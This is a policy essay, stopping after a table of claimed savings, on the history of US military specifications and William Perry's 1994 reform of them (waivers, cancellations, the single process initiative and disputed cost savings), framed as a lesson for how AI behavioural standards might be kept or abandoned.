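# The 1990s retreat from military specifications and what it implies for AI standards

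## Military specifications before 1994 and the case against them

A military specification is a document in which the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon), one of the world's largest buyers, states what a product must be or do before the armed forces will buy it. From the 1950s to the early 1990s, these demanding standards governed purchases as different as nuclear weapons and chocolate chip cookies. In June 1994, in large part to save money, Secretary of Defense William Perry told the services to use them only when no alternative would work.

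An AI behavioural standard is a written requirement on how an AI system must act, or on how its developer must test and monitor its behaviour. For example, a standard might require an AI agent to get a person's approval before it deletes a company's data. Such rules cost money to follow, and it is unclear whether buyers and developers will keep following them once they see how much. The Pentagon's experience with military specifications can inform that question but can't settle it, because it is a single case, decades old and mostly about hardware.

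### Specifications, standards and the documents behind them

The term "milspecs" covers both military specifications and military standards. *Acquisition Reform* (1994), by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), illustrates the difference with an electrical circuit. A specification describes the kind of wire that goes into the circuit, while a standard describes how to fasten the wire and which tests to run on the circuit. Standards could also tell a contractor how to manage its manufacturing and testing.

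Requirements also differ in how much they leave to the supplier. A performance specification sets the required result and lets the supplier choose the method. For example, it might require a radio to run for an average of 500 hours between failures (its mean time between failures, or MTBF). A detail specification fixes the design, materials or method, so it might require the same radio to contain particular components joined by a particular soldering process. A supplier can often meet a performance specification with its existing factory, but the buyer then has to verify that the radio averages 500 hours between failures, which takes much longer than inspecting a solder joint.

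The alternatives to milspecs came largely from outside government. Private bodies such as ASTM, SAE and ISO write non-government standards, including the well-known ISO 9000 series on quality management. Commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products are goods already on the open market that the military buys with little or no change. The Potomac Institute, a policy research organisation, classes COTS equipment as one kind of "dual-use" product, which Congress defined as anything that can meet both military and non-military requirements.

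The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put the number of milspecs at more than 40,000 in its *Report of the Task Force on Specifications and Standards* (1977). By 1994 the same index listed 31,000, according to the DoD Process Action Team's *Blueprint for Change* (1994), the plan behind Perry's order. Private standards bodies had published over 26,000 documents of their own by 1977, many on the same subjects, and the Pentagon had adopted about 1,200 of them.

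Any one contract cited only a small part of the collection, but the milspecs it cited referred to others, and the contractor could be bound by all of them. Drawing on studies by aerospace companies, the Defense Science Board estimated that each cited document referred to an average of eight more, each with references of its own. If none overlapped, a single citation would bring in 8 documents at the first tier, 64 at the second and 512 at the third. Overlap would keep real totals well below that, but they were still large. The White House's *New Ways of Doing Business* gives pre-reform counts of 104 milspecs for the Navy's SLAM missile, 150 for an Air Force infrared satellite system and 467 for an Army device meant to stop troops from firing on their own side.

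Pentagon policy limited this tiering before production. In the early phases of a programme, all milspecs served only as guidance. During engineering development, a contractor had to follow the documents that the contract cited directly, plus the first tier of references. In production, the policy set no limit on tiers. The DoD Process Action Team reported that programmes frequently broke the rule for development. Some buying offices copied an earlier solicitation, including milspecs that the Pentagon had since cancelled or replaced.

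### How one quality specification worked

MIL-Q-9858A, "Quality Program Requirements", shows how compliance could become expensive even when no single requirement was. It was named as a specification but functioned as a standard in GAO's terms, because it regulated how a contractor ran its quality control, whatever the product.

The text was only about nine pages long. It required a contractor to set up a quality programme and to develop, write down and follow its own procedures. A government representative reviewed the procedures and could reject them if they didn't achieve their objectives. On paper, a company was free to write the leanest procedures that worked.

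In practice, according to the Defense Science Board, the specification tended to produce "form without substance". Contractors wrote elaborate procedures to impress the government representative, who worked from a 35-page evaluation handbook, almost four times the length of the specification. When a defect turned up, the contractor too often added a procedure without fixing the root cause. Conformance tests too often measured whether people had followed the procedures, which is easier to check than whether the product was good.

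A second example, MIL-D-1000, covered engineering drawings and offered several levels of strictness. The board found one company whose staff habitually chose the most expensive interpretation of each level. The company cut its drafting costs appreciably after someone noticed that two of the levels allowed freehand sketches or photographs.

MIL-Q-9858A is the closer match to an AI behavioural standard, especially one that requires a developer to write its own testing and monitoring procedures and follow them. The flexibility in its text helped neither side much when using it felt risky.

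### What milspecs were for

Congress created the standardisation programme in 1952 to reduce the variety of items in military stores, have the services use common items, and assure quality. By the 1990s GAO listed four principal purposes for milspecs: to make products work together, provide products that perform in extreme conditions, protect against contractor fraud, and promote competition among contractors.

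Milspecs were also meant to help the Pentagon buy from inexperienced firms, though critics often accused them of keeping companies out. The reasoning was that procurement rules obliged the Pentagon to consider a wide range of bidders, some with little experience. A detailed specification taught such a firm how to make an acceptable product and gave the government leverage if the firm used poor materials. A buyer that can choose its suppliers freely has less need for such detailed specifications.

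The defenders' best argument concerns soldering. The Defense Science Board pointed out that there is no single correct way to solder a joint, but there are many wrong ones. A soldering specification therefore picks a proven method and rules out others that may be just as good. Skilled suppliers will always find this arbitrary, and they will be right, but the buyer accepts it because it also has to guard against unskilled suppliers. Over the years the specifications had become a record of what had gone wrong on past programmes and how to avoid it, which was more than any new engineer could remember.

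The board also judged many milspecs technically superior to their commercial counterparts, because a commercial standard often has to accommodate the weakest performer in an industry. Representatives of the bodies that wrote the commercial standards told the board much the same thing. They had no obvious reason to favor milspecs, so their agreement is some evidence for the board's judgment, at least for the mid-1970s.

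The defenders' other main argument has remained interoperability. Gregory Saunders, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Standardization Program, the office that manages these documents, argued in its journal in 2001 that weapons and communications systems from different makers work together only because people first agreed on a standard. He conceded that a buyer who requires too much interoperability can make a system unaffordable or impossible to build.

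Critics attacked milspecs with anecdotes, some of them false. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) blamed milspecs for $300 hammers and 700-page contracts for chocolate chip cookies, and the Defense Science Board mentioned a fifteen-page specification for chewing gum. The Board thought that any collection of 40,000 documents will contain some ludicrous ones, and that people used these to discredit the rest. One false story, a popular email, traced the width of American railway tracks to a Roman milspec for war chariots. Stephen Lowell, an analyst at the Defense Standardization Program, estimated that people had sent it to him more than 200 times. The Roman army did not fight in chariots, and American railways used more than twenty gauges in 1861. Lowell added that some everyday standards did begin as military or federal specifications, including the four-inch spacing of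 taps on a washbasin and rules for statistical sampling.

### Sixteen years of reports

The Defense Science Board's 1977 study is the best statement of the view that the documents were mostly fine. Pentagon officials had asked a task force, chaired by Joseph Shea, a senior vice president at the defence contractor Raytheon, to examine the costs of unreasonable contract requirements. The task force began with examples of waste collected by earlier studies. The board concluded that in almost every case someone had misread or misapplied a document that already allowed a cheaper course. Government officials applied too many requirements because they wanted to avoid the risk of failure. Contractors complied with all of them because a bid that departed from the terms could lose for that reason alone.

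On a major programme, perhaps half of the "failures" in qualification tests of subsystems were cases in which the equipment worked but missed an essentially arbitrary figure, with little effect on the mission. The task force recommended "tailoring", which meant treating a milspec as a starting point and striking out or relaxing whatever did not suit the programme. Since no manager could do this for hundreds of documents, it advised starting with the ten to twenty that added the most cost. These dealt with matters such as general design, testing, documentation, reliability and quality control, and were rarely product specifications.

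The task force's membership calls for some caution, since most members came from the services or from firms that sold to them, including Boeing and Grumman, and the director of the Pentagon's standards office served as executive secretary. The task force argued, for instance, that a contractor which built its drawings, parts lists and processes around milspecs would pay almost nothing extra to comply with them. That is plausible for a company whose main customer is the military, but one with mostly civilian customers would have to rebuild a working factory for a small part of its business, and might well decide not to bid.

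In 1986 a presidential commission on defence management, led by Hewlett-Packard co-founder David Packard, urged the Pentagon to buy commercial products wherever they would meet its needs. It proposed that programme managers should need a waiver to use a product made to military specifications if a commercial counterpart was available, which is close to the rule Perry imposed in 1994. In *Defense Acquisition Reform, 1960–2009* (2011), J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of the Army, calls greater use of commercial products and practices the fundamental theme of the Packard report. He also records that Perry had led the commission's work on acquisition, the Pentagon's term for developing and buying equipment.

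By 1988 Robert Costello, the Pentagon's chief buyer, had found that the separation between defence and commercial production was "nearly absolute", according to *Costello's Action Plan* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Few firms made both kinds of product in the same plant, and those that served both markets kept the two lines of business rigidly apart. Companies told his staff that government rules were a large part of the reason. Those rules included accounting requirements, so eliminating milspecs would remove only some of the barriers.

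In 1977, critics complained that careless use of milspecs wasted money on particular contracts. A decade later, they complained that the whole system of milspecs cut the Pentagon off from most of American manufacturing. Tailoring the specifications better to each contract addresses the first problem but does much less for the second, because a commercial firm still has to read the documents and negotiate over them before it can bid.

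Little came of any of this. GAO compared the 1994 plan with eight reports issued since 1977 and found that 17 of the plan's 24 recommendations closely matched earlier ones, including 10 of the 13 that the planners considered most important. Some, such as the preference for performance specifications, had been official policy for years.

GAO attributed the failures partly to senior officials, who issued directives but took no personal part in carrying them out. Local commanders also controlled the funds for standardisation work and could move them to tasks they considered more urgent, which left nobody with the staff to revise the documents. In addition, the services had never agreed to one of the earlier initiatives, a working group under the Defense Management Review of 1989 and 1990.

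Incentives may have mattered more than either. The Pentagon calculated a contractor's profit as a percentage of its costs, so a company that found a cheaper way to meet a requirement could expect to earn less. A government manager who waived a milspec saved the Treasury money but took the blame if the part failed. A 1987 study proposed letting programmes keep a share of their savings, but the Pentagon did not act on it. Few complaints reached the people who wrote the documents. Nearly every milspec ended with a tear-off comment form, but the Defense Science Board counted only 105 returned forms, from 30 people, in a thirty-day sample. At that rate the Pentagon would receive about 1,200 comments a year on more than 40,000 documents.

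The board observed that specialists often revised a document to make it more rigorous and ignored what the extra rigour would cost. Documents therefore tended to grow stricter with each revision, and the people who paid for the stricter requirements had no easy way to object.

### What had changed by 1993

As the Cold War ended, defence outlays fell from 6.2 percent of gross domestic product in 1985 to 5.2 percent in 1990 and 3.7 percent in 1995, according to figures Fox reproduces. The Defense Science Board's *Defense Manufacturing Enterprise Strategy* (1993) described a "real crisis" in acquisition, caused by a severely reduced procurement budget and high fixed overheads. A plant that makes only military goods must spread its fixed costs over military orders alone, so each item costs more as orders shrink. The Pentagon could support a separate defence industry while budgets were large,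 but the White House now argued that the country could no longer afford separate military and commercial industrial bases.

Falling budgets also damaged the milspecs themselves. GAO reported that the Pentagon's acquisition workforce had lost 134,000 jobs, or 23 percent, since 1988. The DoD Process Action Team found that the services were eliminating their standards offices' budgets, which left no one to keep 31,000 documents up to date or to take part in the private bodies whose standards might have replaced them. In a changing field, a standard that isn't revised becomes more outdated every year, which strengthens the case against it.

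Electronics was moving fastest. The team wrote that milspecs had defined the state of the art in the 1960s but by 1994 trailed the best commercial practice in many areas. In 1986, the Packard Commission had already put military microchips three to five years behind commercial ones. The Pentagon's own rules called for a review of each milspec every five years, while the team described product cycles lasting months. Perry told reporters that industry had moved far ahead of the military in electronics. An electronics buyer who insisted on the milspec could therefore end up paying more for an older part.

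The case against military specifications was weaker for some products. The team acknowledged that munitions, submarines and nuclear weapons had no commercial equivalents, and that some products had no adequate non-government standard. In some cases, industry itself used the military standard. The White House also accepted that commercial technology would not meet every military need. GAO criticised the planners for not identifying which kinds of purchase stood to gain most, and one official commenting on a draft complained of a "grab bag" of practices for every programme regardless of its needs.

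Perry returned to the Pentagon as deputy secretary in 1993, mainly, by his own account, to reform acquisition. He based his plan on the Packard report and turned down suggestions for another commission. That August, his deputies set up the Process Action Team. Fox notes that such teams were meant to find ways to carry out policies the leadership had already largely settled, and that this team's charter spelled out what the secretary wanted. The team's report, *Blueprint for Change*, is therefore good evidence of what the reformers believed and how they meant to proceed, but it carries less weight as an independent finding that milspecs did more harm than good.

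The team's diagnosis was close to Shea's. It defended the principle of specifications, noted that all major commercial buyers use them, and said the fundamental problem was milspecs that were badly written, badly applied and not tailored. For seventeen years the Pentagon had encouraged its managers to ask for exceptions to milspecs, but few had seen any advantage in asking. Unlike Shea, the team proposed that major programmes do without milspecs unless a senior official approved their use, so a cautious manager who wanted one would have to make the case for it. Perry accepted the plan in the Department of Defense's June 1994 memorandum, *Specs and Standards*.

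## The 1994 directive and how it was carried out

Perry signed his memorandum on 29 June 1994, and most of it took effect at once. Much of it repeated earlier advice. The main practical change was that buyers now needed a senior official's permission to use a milspec.

### What Perry ordered

The Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994) ranked the kinds of specification that buyers could use for new systems, major modifications, upgrades and commercial items. Buyers had to use a performance specification if practicable, and otherwise a non-government standard. Perry allowed milspecs only as a last resort and with a waiver, when the Pentagon needed an exact design because no acceptable non-government standard existed or because the alternatives would not be cost-effective.

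A programme's Milestone Decision Authority, the official who decides whether it may enter its next phase, could grant waivers. On the largest programmes, where that official sat in the Secretary's office, the service's acquisition chief could grant them instead. One waiver could cover a whole class of items for up to two years. Buyers did not need a waiver to reorder items already in the inventory.

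Perry also limited how many tiers of referenced documents were binding. The old policy had set no limit during production. Now a production contractor had to follow the specifications its contract cited and the first tier of references in the equipment specifications. Lower-tier documents became guidance unless the contract cited them directly. In the Defense Science Board's illustration, a single citation would now bring in 8 further documents instead of 584. But documents listed on engineering drawings counted as first-tier references, so a contractor with many drawings could still face a long list.

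Management and manufacturing standards, which told a contractor how to run its factory, became guidance only. According to *Canceling Policy Requirements for Waivers to Cite Military Detail Specifications* (2012), by the Army's standardisation manager Karim Abdian, these standards dictated Pentagon methods for quality, supplier management, reliability prediction and other tasks that clashed with commercial practice. Perry asked for a plan to either cancel each standard, retire it from new designs, hand it to a private standards body, rewrite it as a performance requirement, or justify keeping it. The work was to start with ten standards an industry panel had picked and finish within two years if possible.

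Perry also told the services to replace much of their testing and inspection with private standards and with process controls, which monitor production as it runs so that fewer defects reach the end of the line. This fits badly with his preference for performance specifications, because a buyer who no longer dictates the method has to check whether the result is good enough. William McNally, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had worked in contracting and supported the reform's aims, noted in *Will Commercial Specifications Meet Our Future Air Power Needs?* (1998) that performance specifications may need more testing for that reason.

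Perry ordered contract language inviting contractors to propose private standards in place of milspecs. The order covered new contracts worth $100,000 or more and existing ones worth $500,000 or more with substantial work left. The defence buying rules contained a clause on such substitutions until October 2020, when the Pentagon removed it as no longer necessary (Federal Register, 2020).

Perry exempted only naval nuclear propulsion by name, citing a 1984 law on the naval reactor programme. The Director of Naval Nuclear Propulsion would continue to decide which specifications applied to the reactors and machinery that drive nuclear ships and submarines, and would also rule on exceptions to the limit on references. The exemption did not cover the rest of the vessel. The planners had also described munitions as having no commercial equivalent, but munitions got no exemption, so their buyers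 had to apply for waivers.

Perry claimed less for the memorandum than its later reputation suggests. He called the new policies "not a total solution" and wrote that the problem of unique military systems began earlier, when the services decided what they wanted a system to do. If a service asks for an aircraft unlike any civilian one, it will need unusual parts no matter which documents its buyers cite.

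### What the waiver changed

According to Paul Kaminski, then the Pentagon's chief buyer, the waiver reversed managers' incentives "practically overnight" (*Institutionalizing Standards Reform*, 1996). Managers had once risked their careers by leaving out an approved milspec, and now they had to justify citing one.

Needing a waiver made it immediately troublesome to cite a milspec, whereas any harm from leaving one out might not show until the equipment reached the field years later. This difference was probably enough to change managers' behaviour, even without new information about which documents were worth their cost, because few managers had ever chosen milspecs by comparing the alternatives.

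Abdian recalled that after the directive, contracts went from requiring hundreds of specifications and standards to requiring a few, if any. McNally's Air Force examples include depot maintenance of the C-130 transport aircraft, which went from 200 to 5, and the Milstar communications satellite, which went from 110 to 43. For the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, Kaminski described how a 137-page work statement citing 87 milspecs was replaced by a two-page performance specification citing none. Congress had also freed that programme from many procurement laws, so it isn't a clean test of dropping milspecs.

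### Reviewing 29,000 documents

Perry's planners put the cost of the programme at $388 million over six years, about half of it already funded. GAO found that the planners could not support this estimate, and that officials expected trouble finding both the money and the staff. It also criticised how the planners intended to measure progress. Their list of indicators had shrunk from about fifty to twelve, and most of these only recorded whether an event had taken place or counted documents. They could not show whether equipment was getting cheaper or whether military and civilian production were merging. McNally complained in 1998 that the only measures he knew of were still counts of milspecs and projected savings.

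By November 1996, Kaminski reported, the services had screened every document in the index, cancelled over 4,400 and inactivated more than 2,600. Engineers may no longer use an inactivated document for new designs, but it stays available to support older equipment. Cancellation is more drastic, but it restricts only the military. According to the Defense Standardization Program's *Canceled Documents*, Pentagon staff must stop buying to a cancelled document unless they have a waiver. The cancellation notice may suggest a replacement, which the user still has to evaluate.

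In early 2001 the Defense Standardization Program declared the reform finished. Its director, Gregory Saunders, reported in its journal that the services had reviewed more than 29,000 documents, cancelled more than 9,600 and inactivated another 8,100. A few hundred others awaited private standards that might replace them.

The programme's own publications give different figures for how many documents the Pentagon cancelled without replacement. In the 2001 journal, the 9,600 cancellations include 3,500 documents replaced by private standards, performance specifications, descriptions of commercial items or guidance handbooks, which leaves about 6,100 without a replacement. The Defense Standardization Program's later guide to private standards reports 9,600 cancelled without replacement and "another 3,500" superseded by other documents, which brings total cancellations to 13,100, or about 45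 percent of everything reviewed.

The journal's version seems more likely to be right. Saunders wrote it as the work ended, and a later editor could easily have changed "including" to "another". Abdian's totals also fit that version slightly better. He reports that the wider inventory, which includes handbooks, fell from roughly 40,000 documents to somewhat over 30,000. But new documents were added to that inventory during the same years, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

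Private standards filled part of the gap. The Pentagon had adopted about 1,200 of them by 1977 and over 7,500 by late 1996, and Saunders (2016) later put them at nearly a third of the documents in the Pentagon's database. But someone has to write these standards and keep them up to date, and the Pentagon gave its engineers little money to help. Participants raised this problem repeatedly at the October 2000 workshop that produced the National Research Council's *The Impact of Acquisition Reform on Department of Defense Specifications and Standards* (2002).

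According to the National Academies' *Workshop Session 1*, Stephen Lowell of the standardisation office said that his programme called for government participation in private standards bodies but provided no funds for it. Gary Adams, from the Air Force's aircraft development centre, said the discretionary budget for this work was zero. Lowell also reported that the reform of milspecs was 98 percent complete, while the corresponding private standards work was 70 percent complete. The Pentagon could cancel a milspec by issuing a notice, but replacing one required a committee of experts with time to attend meetings.

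### The Navy's delay

The Army and Air Force completed their reviews on budget and on schedule, but the Navy missed both its budget and its own deadline. Lorell, Drezner and Lowell (2001), in *Reforming Mil-Specs*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared the three services and interviewed officials to find out why. They tentatively attributed the Navy's difficulties to the unique structure of its acquisition bureaucracy and to substantive concerns about the reform itself.

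An awkward bureaucracy would have slowed any review of this size, whatever the merits of the documents. Substantive concerns would suggest that some Navy specialists thought particular documents were worth keeping, so part of the delay may have come from careful review. The RAND team left both possibilities open. Its suggestions included changing the direction of the reforms as well as looking for ways to make them cheaper and faster.

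The other two services finished on time, but that is weak evidence that they reviewed their documents well. A service could meet its schedule either by judging each document correctly or by cancelling documents quickly, and the number of cancellations does not show which it did.

### One process per factory

Perry's 1994 rules mostly affected new contracts, and the planners seem to have underestimated the problem this created. If a factory won a new contract that allowed commercial methods while it was still working on older ones that cited milspecs, it had to run both systems at once. Bergan (1997), in *An Assessment of the Implementation of the Single Process Initiative*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, argued that this mixture made factories less efficient. Kaminski described one plant that used eight soldering specifications, five for the government and three for commercial customers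 buying similar products. Its workers had to train on all eight, and the company kept eight sets of production documents.

In December 1995 Perry extended the reform to existing contracts. The Department of Defense's *Common Systems/ISO-9000/Expedited Block Changes* ordered "block changes", in which a single agreement changed the management and manufacturing requirements in all of a facility's contracts. A contractor proposed one process for the whole site, and the government contracting officer assigned there coordinated the response. The government could approve the change only if it was technically acceptable. This became known as the single process initiative, and the Pentagon aimed to decide on and carry out each proposal within 120 days.

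The first agreement covered assembly work at Texas Instruments. According to Kaminski, about 65 variations on 38 defence specifications had governed that work, and eight commercial ones replaced them. An agreement with Raytheon changed 884 contracts at 16 facilities. After nearly a year, more than 100 contractors had proposed over 500 changes, and the Pentagon had modified about 170 processes. Kaminski was promoting his own programme, and most of the proposals were still pending. But the agreements show that a customer with hundreds of separate contracts could rewrite them together.

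The government asked for something in return, such as a lower price, in only about a tenth of the proposals. On a fixed-price contract, a company that cuts its costs keeps the savings until the parties negotiate a new price. The initiative therefore gave contractors a reason to look for cheaper processes, unlike the usual method of setting profit as a percentage of cost. The government relied on lower prices in future contracts for its share of the savings.

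### A preference that many people took for a ban

Critics of the reform objected to how the services applied Perry's memorandum, and rarely to its text. McNally called the implementation "overzealous". While teaching at the Defense Systems Management College between 1993 and 1996, he heard from acquisition managers about an unwritten Army rule that a manager who wanted a programme approved should not bring in any milspecs. The official who granted waivers often also decided the programme's future, so managers had good reason not to test the rule.

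Some managers got around the directive by copying the text of a milspec into the contract without its number, or by citing the document "for guidance only" while hoping the contractor would follow it. McNally reported that this left companies unsure what the government required. These workarounds also made the official statistics less reliable, because a contract could appear to contain no milspecs while still imposing their requirements.

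A study for the Defense Standardization Program suggests that by June 1998 managers were no longer pasting milspecs into solicitations on a large scale. The contractor Litton/PRC reviewed 25 solicitations from a two-week period that month, for goods and services ranging from hay balers to hypersonic weapons. It judged that 22 of them described the product or service in performance terms, and found that six cited military standards. The requirements had hardly changed in the resulting contracts. If pasting had still been widespread, the reviewers should have seen far more instructions on how to do the work. But the sample was small, the judgments were subjective, and the office running the reform had commissioned the study. Litton/PRC also thought it was too early to say whether performance requirements were producing better purchases.

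The services also differed on which standards they allowed. McNally cites MIL-STD-1388, a standard on planning for maintenance and supply, which one service allowed and another did not. A company working for both could face two sets of requirements in the same factory, which the single process initiative was meant to prevent.

Officials replied that people had misread the memorandum. In 1996 Kaminski called it "a popular myth" that the Pentagon was discarding all its specifications and standards, and said it was discarding only the unnecessary ones. Lowell told the 2000 workshop that people had wrongly taken the memorandum as an order to get rid of every milspec. The National Academies committee that organised the workshop likewise wrote that many had understood the memorandum as rescinding military-unique standards. The committee's task was to record the discussion, so it did not judge who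 was to blame.

The officials are right about the text, since Perry plainly allowed milspecs with a waiver. But careful readers misread it too. The plan Perry approved had recommended that the Pentagon "prohibit" milspecs on every category of acquisition programme unless a senior official authorised them. In *Facilitating Effective Reform in Army Acquisition*, a RAND study of how the Army's buyers were responding, Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues (1997) summarised this part of the reform as "the discontinued use of military specifications and standards". In January 1996 the Army extended the waiver rule to spare parts and repeat purchases, although Perry had said that reorders did not need waivers.

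In 1977 the Defense Science Board had found that managers cited milspecs too freely because leaving one out felt dangerous. After 1994 many had the opposite fear and left them out. In both periods a cautious manager could avoid deciding whether a particular document was useful. Perry had wanted managers to decide that case by case, but requiring a waiver was a blunt way to encourage this, and most of the pressure was against citing milspecs.

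Some people at the workshop worried that the loss of mandatory milspecs had weakened engineers in their arguments with programme managers. Programme managers answer for cost and schedule, while engineers answer for whether the equipment works, and the two groups have always argued. Engineers had been able to cite a mandatory milspec to justify a test. Without one, the discussion of whether to pay for the test depended more on the knowledge and integrity of the people in the room. Participants said that the Air Force had introduced new policies on operational safety and airworthiness to restore some of the lost discipline. These were opinions, not measurements, but a review of individual documents could easily miss this use of mandatory standards.

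Abdian reports that Pentagon guidance dropped the waiver requirement in October 2004, that a memorandum confirmed this across the department in March 2005, and that the Army cancelled its stricter version that April. Officials believed the new habits had taken hold. The Defense Standardization Program's *Document Waivers* instead attributes the change to a manual issued in September 2014, perhaps because updating the formal manual took years. The preference for private standards outlasted the waiver requirement. Federal Register (2019), a rule implementing a newer statute on the subject, states that military-unique standards should not appear in commercial contracts at all.

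### Military standards in civilian use

Some of the Pentagon's standards were already in wide civilian use, and aerospace companies discovered how much they relied on them when the cancellations began. McNally reports particular concern over documents that defined as much as a third of the parts on most aircraft being built. The Aerospace Industries Association complained that the Pentagon was cancelling documents that represented the best commercial practice, which left companies to write the replacements. The association set up an "early warning" group to watch for proposed cancellations, and Kaminski said the Pentagon would keep a document if someone gave it a compelling reason to.

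Of the cancelled standards, the quality standard MIL-Q-9858A had the most influence afterward. Bergan reports that a study commissioned by Perry put it first on a list of ten regulations driving up contractors' costs, which made it an obvious target for the reformers. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1996 and turned to the ISO 9000 series, which derives partly from it.

The usual account of that descent begins with the original MIL-Q-9858 of 1959. NATO drew on it for its own requirements for contractors in the late 1960s, and Britain's defence ministry adapted the NATO version. British Standard 5750 took the approach into civilian industry in 1979 and became the main basis for ISO 9000 in 1987. Each version kept the central idea that a company should write down its own quality system, follow it, and let an outsider check. The wording and enforcement changed a good deal, as committees from many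 countries shaped the text and private auditors took over from the government representative.

ISO 9000 spread much further than its ancestor, MIL-Q-9858A. Ira Epstein wrote in the Defense Standardization Program's journal that more than 343,000 organisations had registered under ISO 9000 by 2001, and that the US Food and Drug Administration had rewritten its manufacturing rules to conform to it. One likely reason for its spread is that a company could show the same certificate to all its customers, whereas compliance with MIL-Q-9858A mattered mainly to the military. Registration shows that a company passed an audit, but it is weaker evidence that the company's products improved. The Defense Science Board had made much the same complaint about MIL-Q-9858A.

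Civilian manufacturers adopted MIL-STD-810 more loosely. It describes laboratory tests of how equipment withstands heat, cold, humidity, dust, shock and vibration. The Pentagon kept it through the reform and issued a new edition in 2000. Makers of laptops, phones and watches now advertise that their products meet it, although no government body certifies the claim. Users of the standard are supposed to choose and adjust the tests to suit the conditions they expect. This flexibility saves military buyers from paying for irrelevant tests, but it also lets a phone maker run a few of the easier ones in its own laboratory and claim to meet the standard.

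## How much money the reform saved

By 1997 the services were claiming that acquisition reform had cut the cost of their weapons by $29 billion. Auditors found that only a quarter of this would come out of approved budgets by 2002. Very little of the evidence separates the effect of dropping milspecs from those of the other reforms then under way.

### What Perry promised

At his press conference on the reform, Perry said it would raise the Pentagon's costs in the first year and save billions of dollars after that. He thought savings on electronics alone could reach about $700 million. In October 1994 GAO reported that officials had not identified any reliable data to support these statements.

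The Process Action Team's charter required it to quantify the benefits of its recommendations. Fourteen of the 24 recommendations referred to savings, but the team gave dollar amounts for only two, both from limited trials by a single service or agency. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon was changing so many things at once that nobody could isolate the effect of any one change. That was a fair explanation, but it meant nobody could properly check Perry's promise. Later estimates have had the same problem.

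Some advocates promised much larger savings. *Cheaper, Faster, Better?* (Lorell, Lowell and colleagues, 2000), a RAND study for the Air Force, cites a claim that merging the civilian and military industrial bases could save up to $45 billion a year. The Pentagon expected savings from the reform to help pay for new weapons, according to *Defense Acquisition Reform*, a briefing by the Congressional Research Service.

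### The 18 percent premium

In 1994 Perry asked the consulting firm Coopers & Lybrand to measure what the Pentagon's rules cost its contractors. The consultants worked with TASC, an engineering firm that knew government procurement, at ten contractor sites representing a cross-section of the industry. They concentrated on about 130 regulations and standards that earlier reviewers had identified as expensive.

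A company's accounts normally sort costs into categories such as salaries and supplies, which don't show what a particular rule costs. The consultants therefore used activity-based costing, which assigns costs to tasks, such as preparing a report for the government. They asked managers at each site how the cost of each task would change if the company followed the best commercial practice instead of the Pentagon's rule. In December 1994 they concluded that the rules raised the price of what the Pentagon bought by 18 percent.

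This figure is based on managers' estimates of how a hypothetical factory would run, and their companies stood to gain if the Pentagon dropped the rules. GAO reviewed the Pentagon's response in 1996 but did not evaluate the quality of the underlying data.

Even if the 18 percent figure was right, much of the premium had nothing to do with milspecs. The study identified more than 120 "cost drivers", and the top ten accounted for nearly half of the premium. Only three of the ten were milspecs. MIL-Q-9858A headed the list, another required the Pentagon to approve changes to a product's technical documentation, and the third covered engineering drawings. The other seven included the Truth in Negotiations Act, which makes contractors certify the cost data behind their prices, as well as accounting standards, rules on government property and the daily work of dealing with auditors and inspectors.

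The top ten together added almost 9 percentage points to prices. If each had contributed equally, the three milspecs would have added less than 3 points. The three probably added more than that, because MIL-Q-9858A was the most expensive item, and there may have been other milspecs further down the list. Even so, if Perry had cancelled every milspec, a large part of the premium would have remained.

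The consultants also acknowledged that they had measured only the rules' costs, not their benefits, and urged caution in using the study to predict budget savings. Lorell and colleagues add that the study assumed contractors' profits and the price of materials would stay the same once the rules were gone. It did not examine how deregulation would affect competition or the quality of the equipment. A contractor freed from an expensive reporting rule might, for example, keep the savings as profit if it had no serious competitor.

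Lorell and colleagues note that several later studies put the premium much lower. RAND later published a separate review of the savings estimates, *An overview of acquisition reform cost savings estimates* (Lorell and Graser, 2001).

### What ten contractors planned to save

In September 1994 the Pentagon set up a "reinvention laboratory" in which contractors, auditors and buying offices looked for oversight they could do without. By the end of 1995 its ten contractors had identified changes that they expected to save about $119 million. GAO compared this with the value-added base of their contracts (total cost minus materials and subcontracts), which was about $9.6 billion. The expected savings were 1.2 percent of that base, which GAO rounded to 1 percent.

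If these contractors could have eliminated the whole premium, they could have expected to save roughly $1.5 billion, since removing an 18 percent markup lowers a price by about 15 percent. They had found savings of about a twelfth of that amount.

GAO's main explanation was that Coopers & Lybrand had counted the cost of the rules without their benefits. The laboratory's participants examined the rules one by one and found that some made good business sense. In other cases, the contractor would have imposed a similar requirement on itself. Commercial manufacturers also inspect their products and want to know early when a project is running over budget. When the Pentagon cancels such a rule, it saves only the difference in cost between its own version and whatever the company does instead.

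The Pentagon objected that the 1 percent figure came from work in progress and that drawing conclusions from it was "pure speculation". Participants had not yet put a value on many of their projects, and officials expected the savings to grow. They had never expected to eliminate the whole 18 percent premium. They pointed to one participant that had measured a premium of 9 percent and was aiming to save 5 percent a year.

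GAO replied that it would be misleading to cite one participant and ignore the other nine. Participants told GAO in March 1996 that it would be difficult to increase the savings substantially in the near term, and four of the ten contractors were not actively looking for more ways to do so.

The Pentagon was right that fifteen months is a short trial, especially since it expected that, for most contractors, the costs of switching to facility-wide processes would at first equal or exceed the savings. But GAO's explanation for the gap would still apply after ten years, because a company that takes over a useful practice from the government still has to pay for it. The eventual savings from cutting these rules were probably well below 18 percent, and the 1 percent figure is too early and too narrow to show how far below. Both figures also cover oversight in general, so neither measures the effect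 of milspec reform.

### The $29 billion claim

In March 1996 the Pentagon's chief buyer asked the services for consistent data on what acquisition reform was saving. They reported reductions of about $29 billion on 63 major weapon programmes, mostly by comparing the 1997 budget with the 1995 budget, which reflected pre-reform plans. GAO reviewed the claims in October 1997 and sorted them by when the savings would occur and whether the money had been in an approved budget.

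| Reductions the services claimed | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Before fiscal year 1995, never budgeted | $5.6 billion |
| 1995 to 2002, from approved budgets | $7.2 billion |
| 1995 to 2002, never budgeted | $2.3 billion |
| After 2002 | $13.9 billion |

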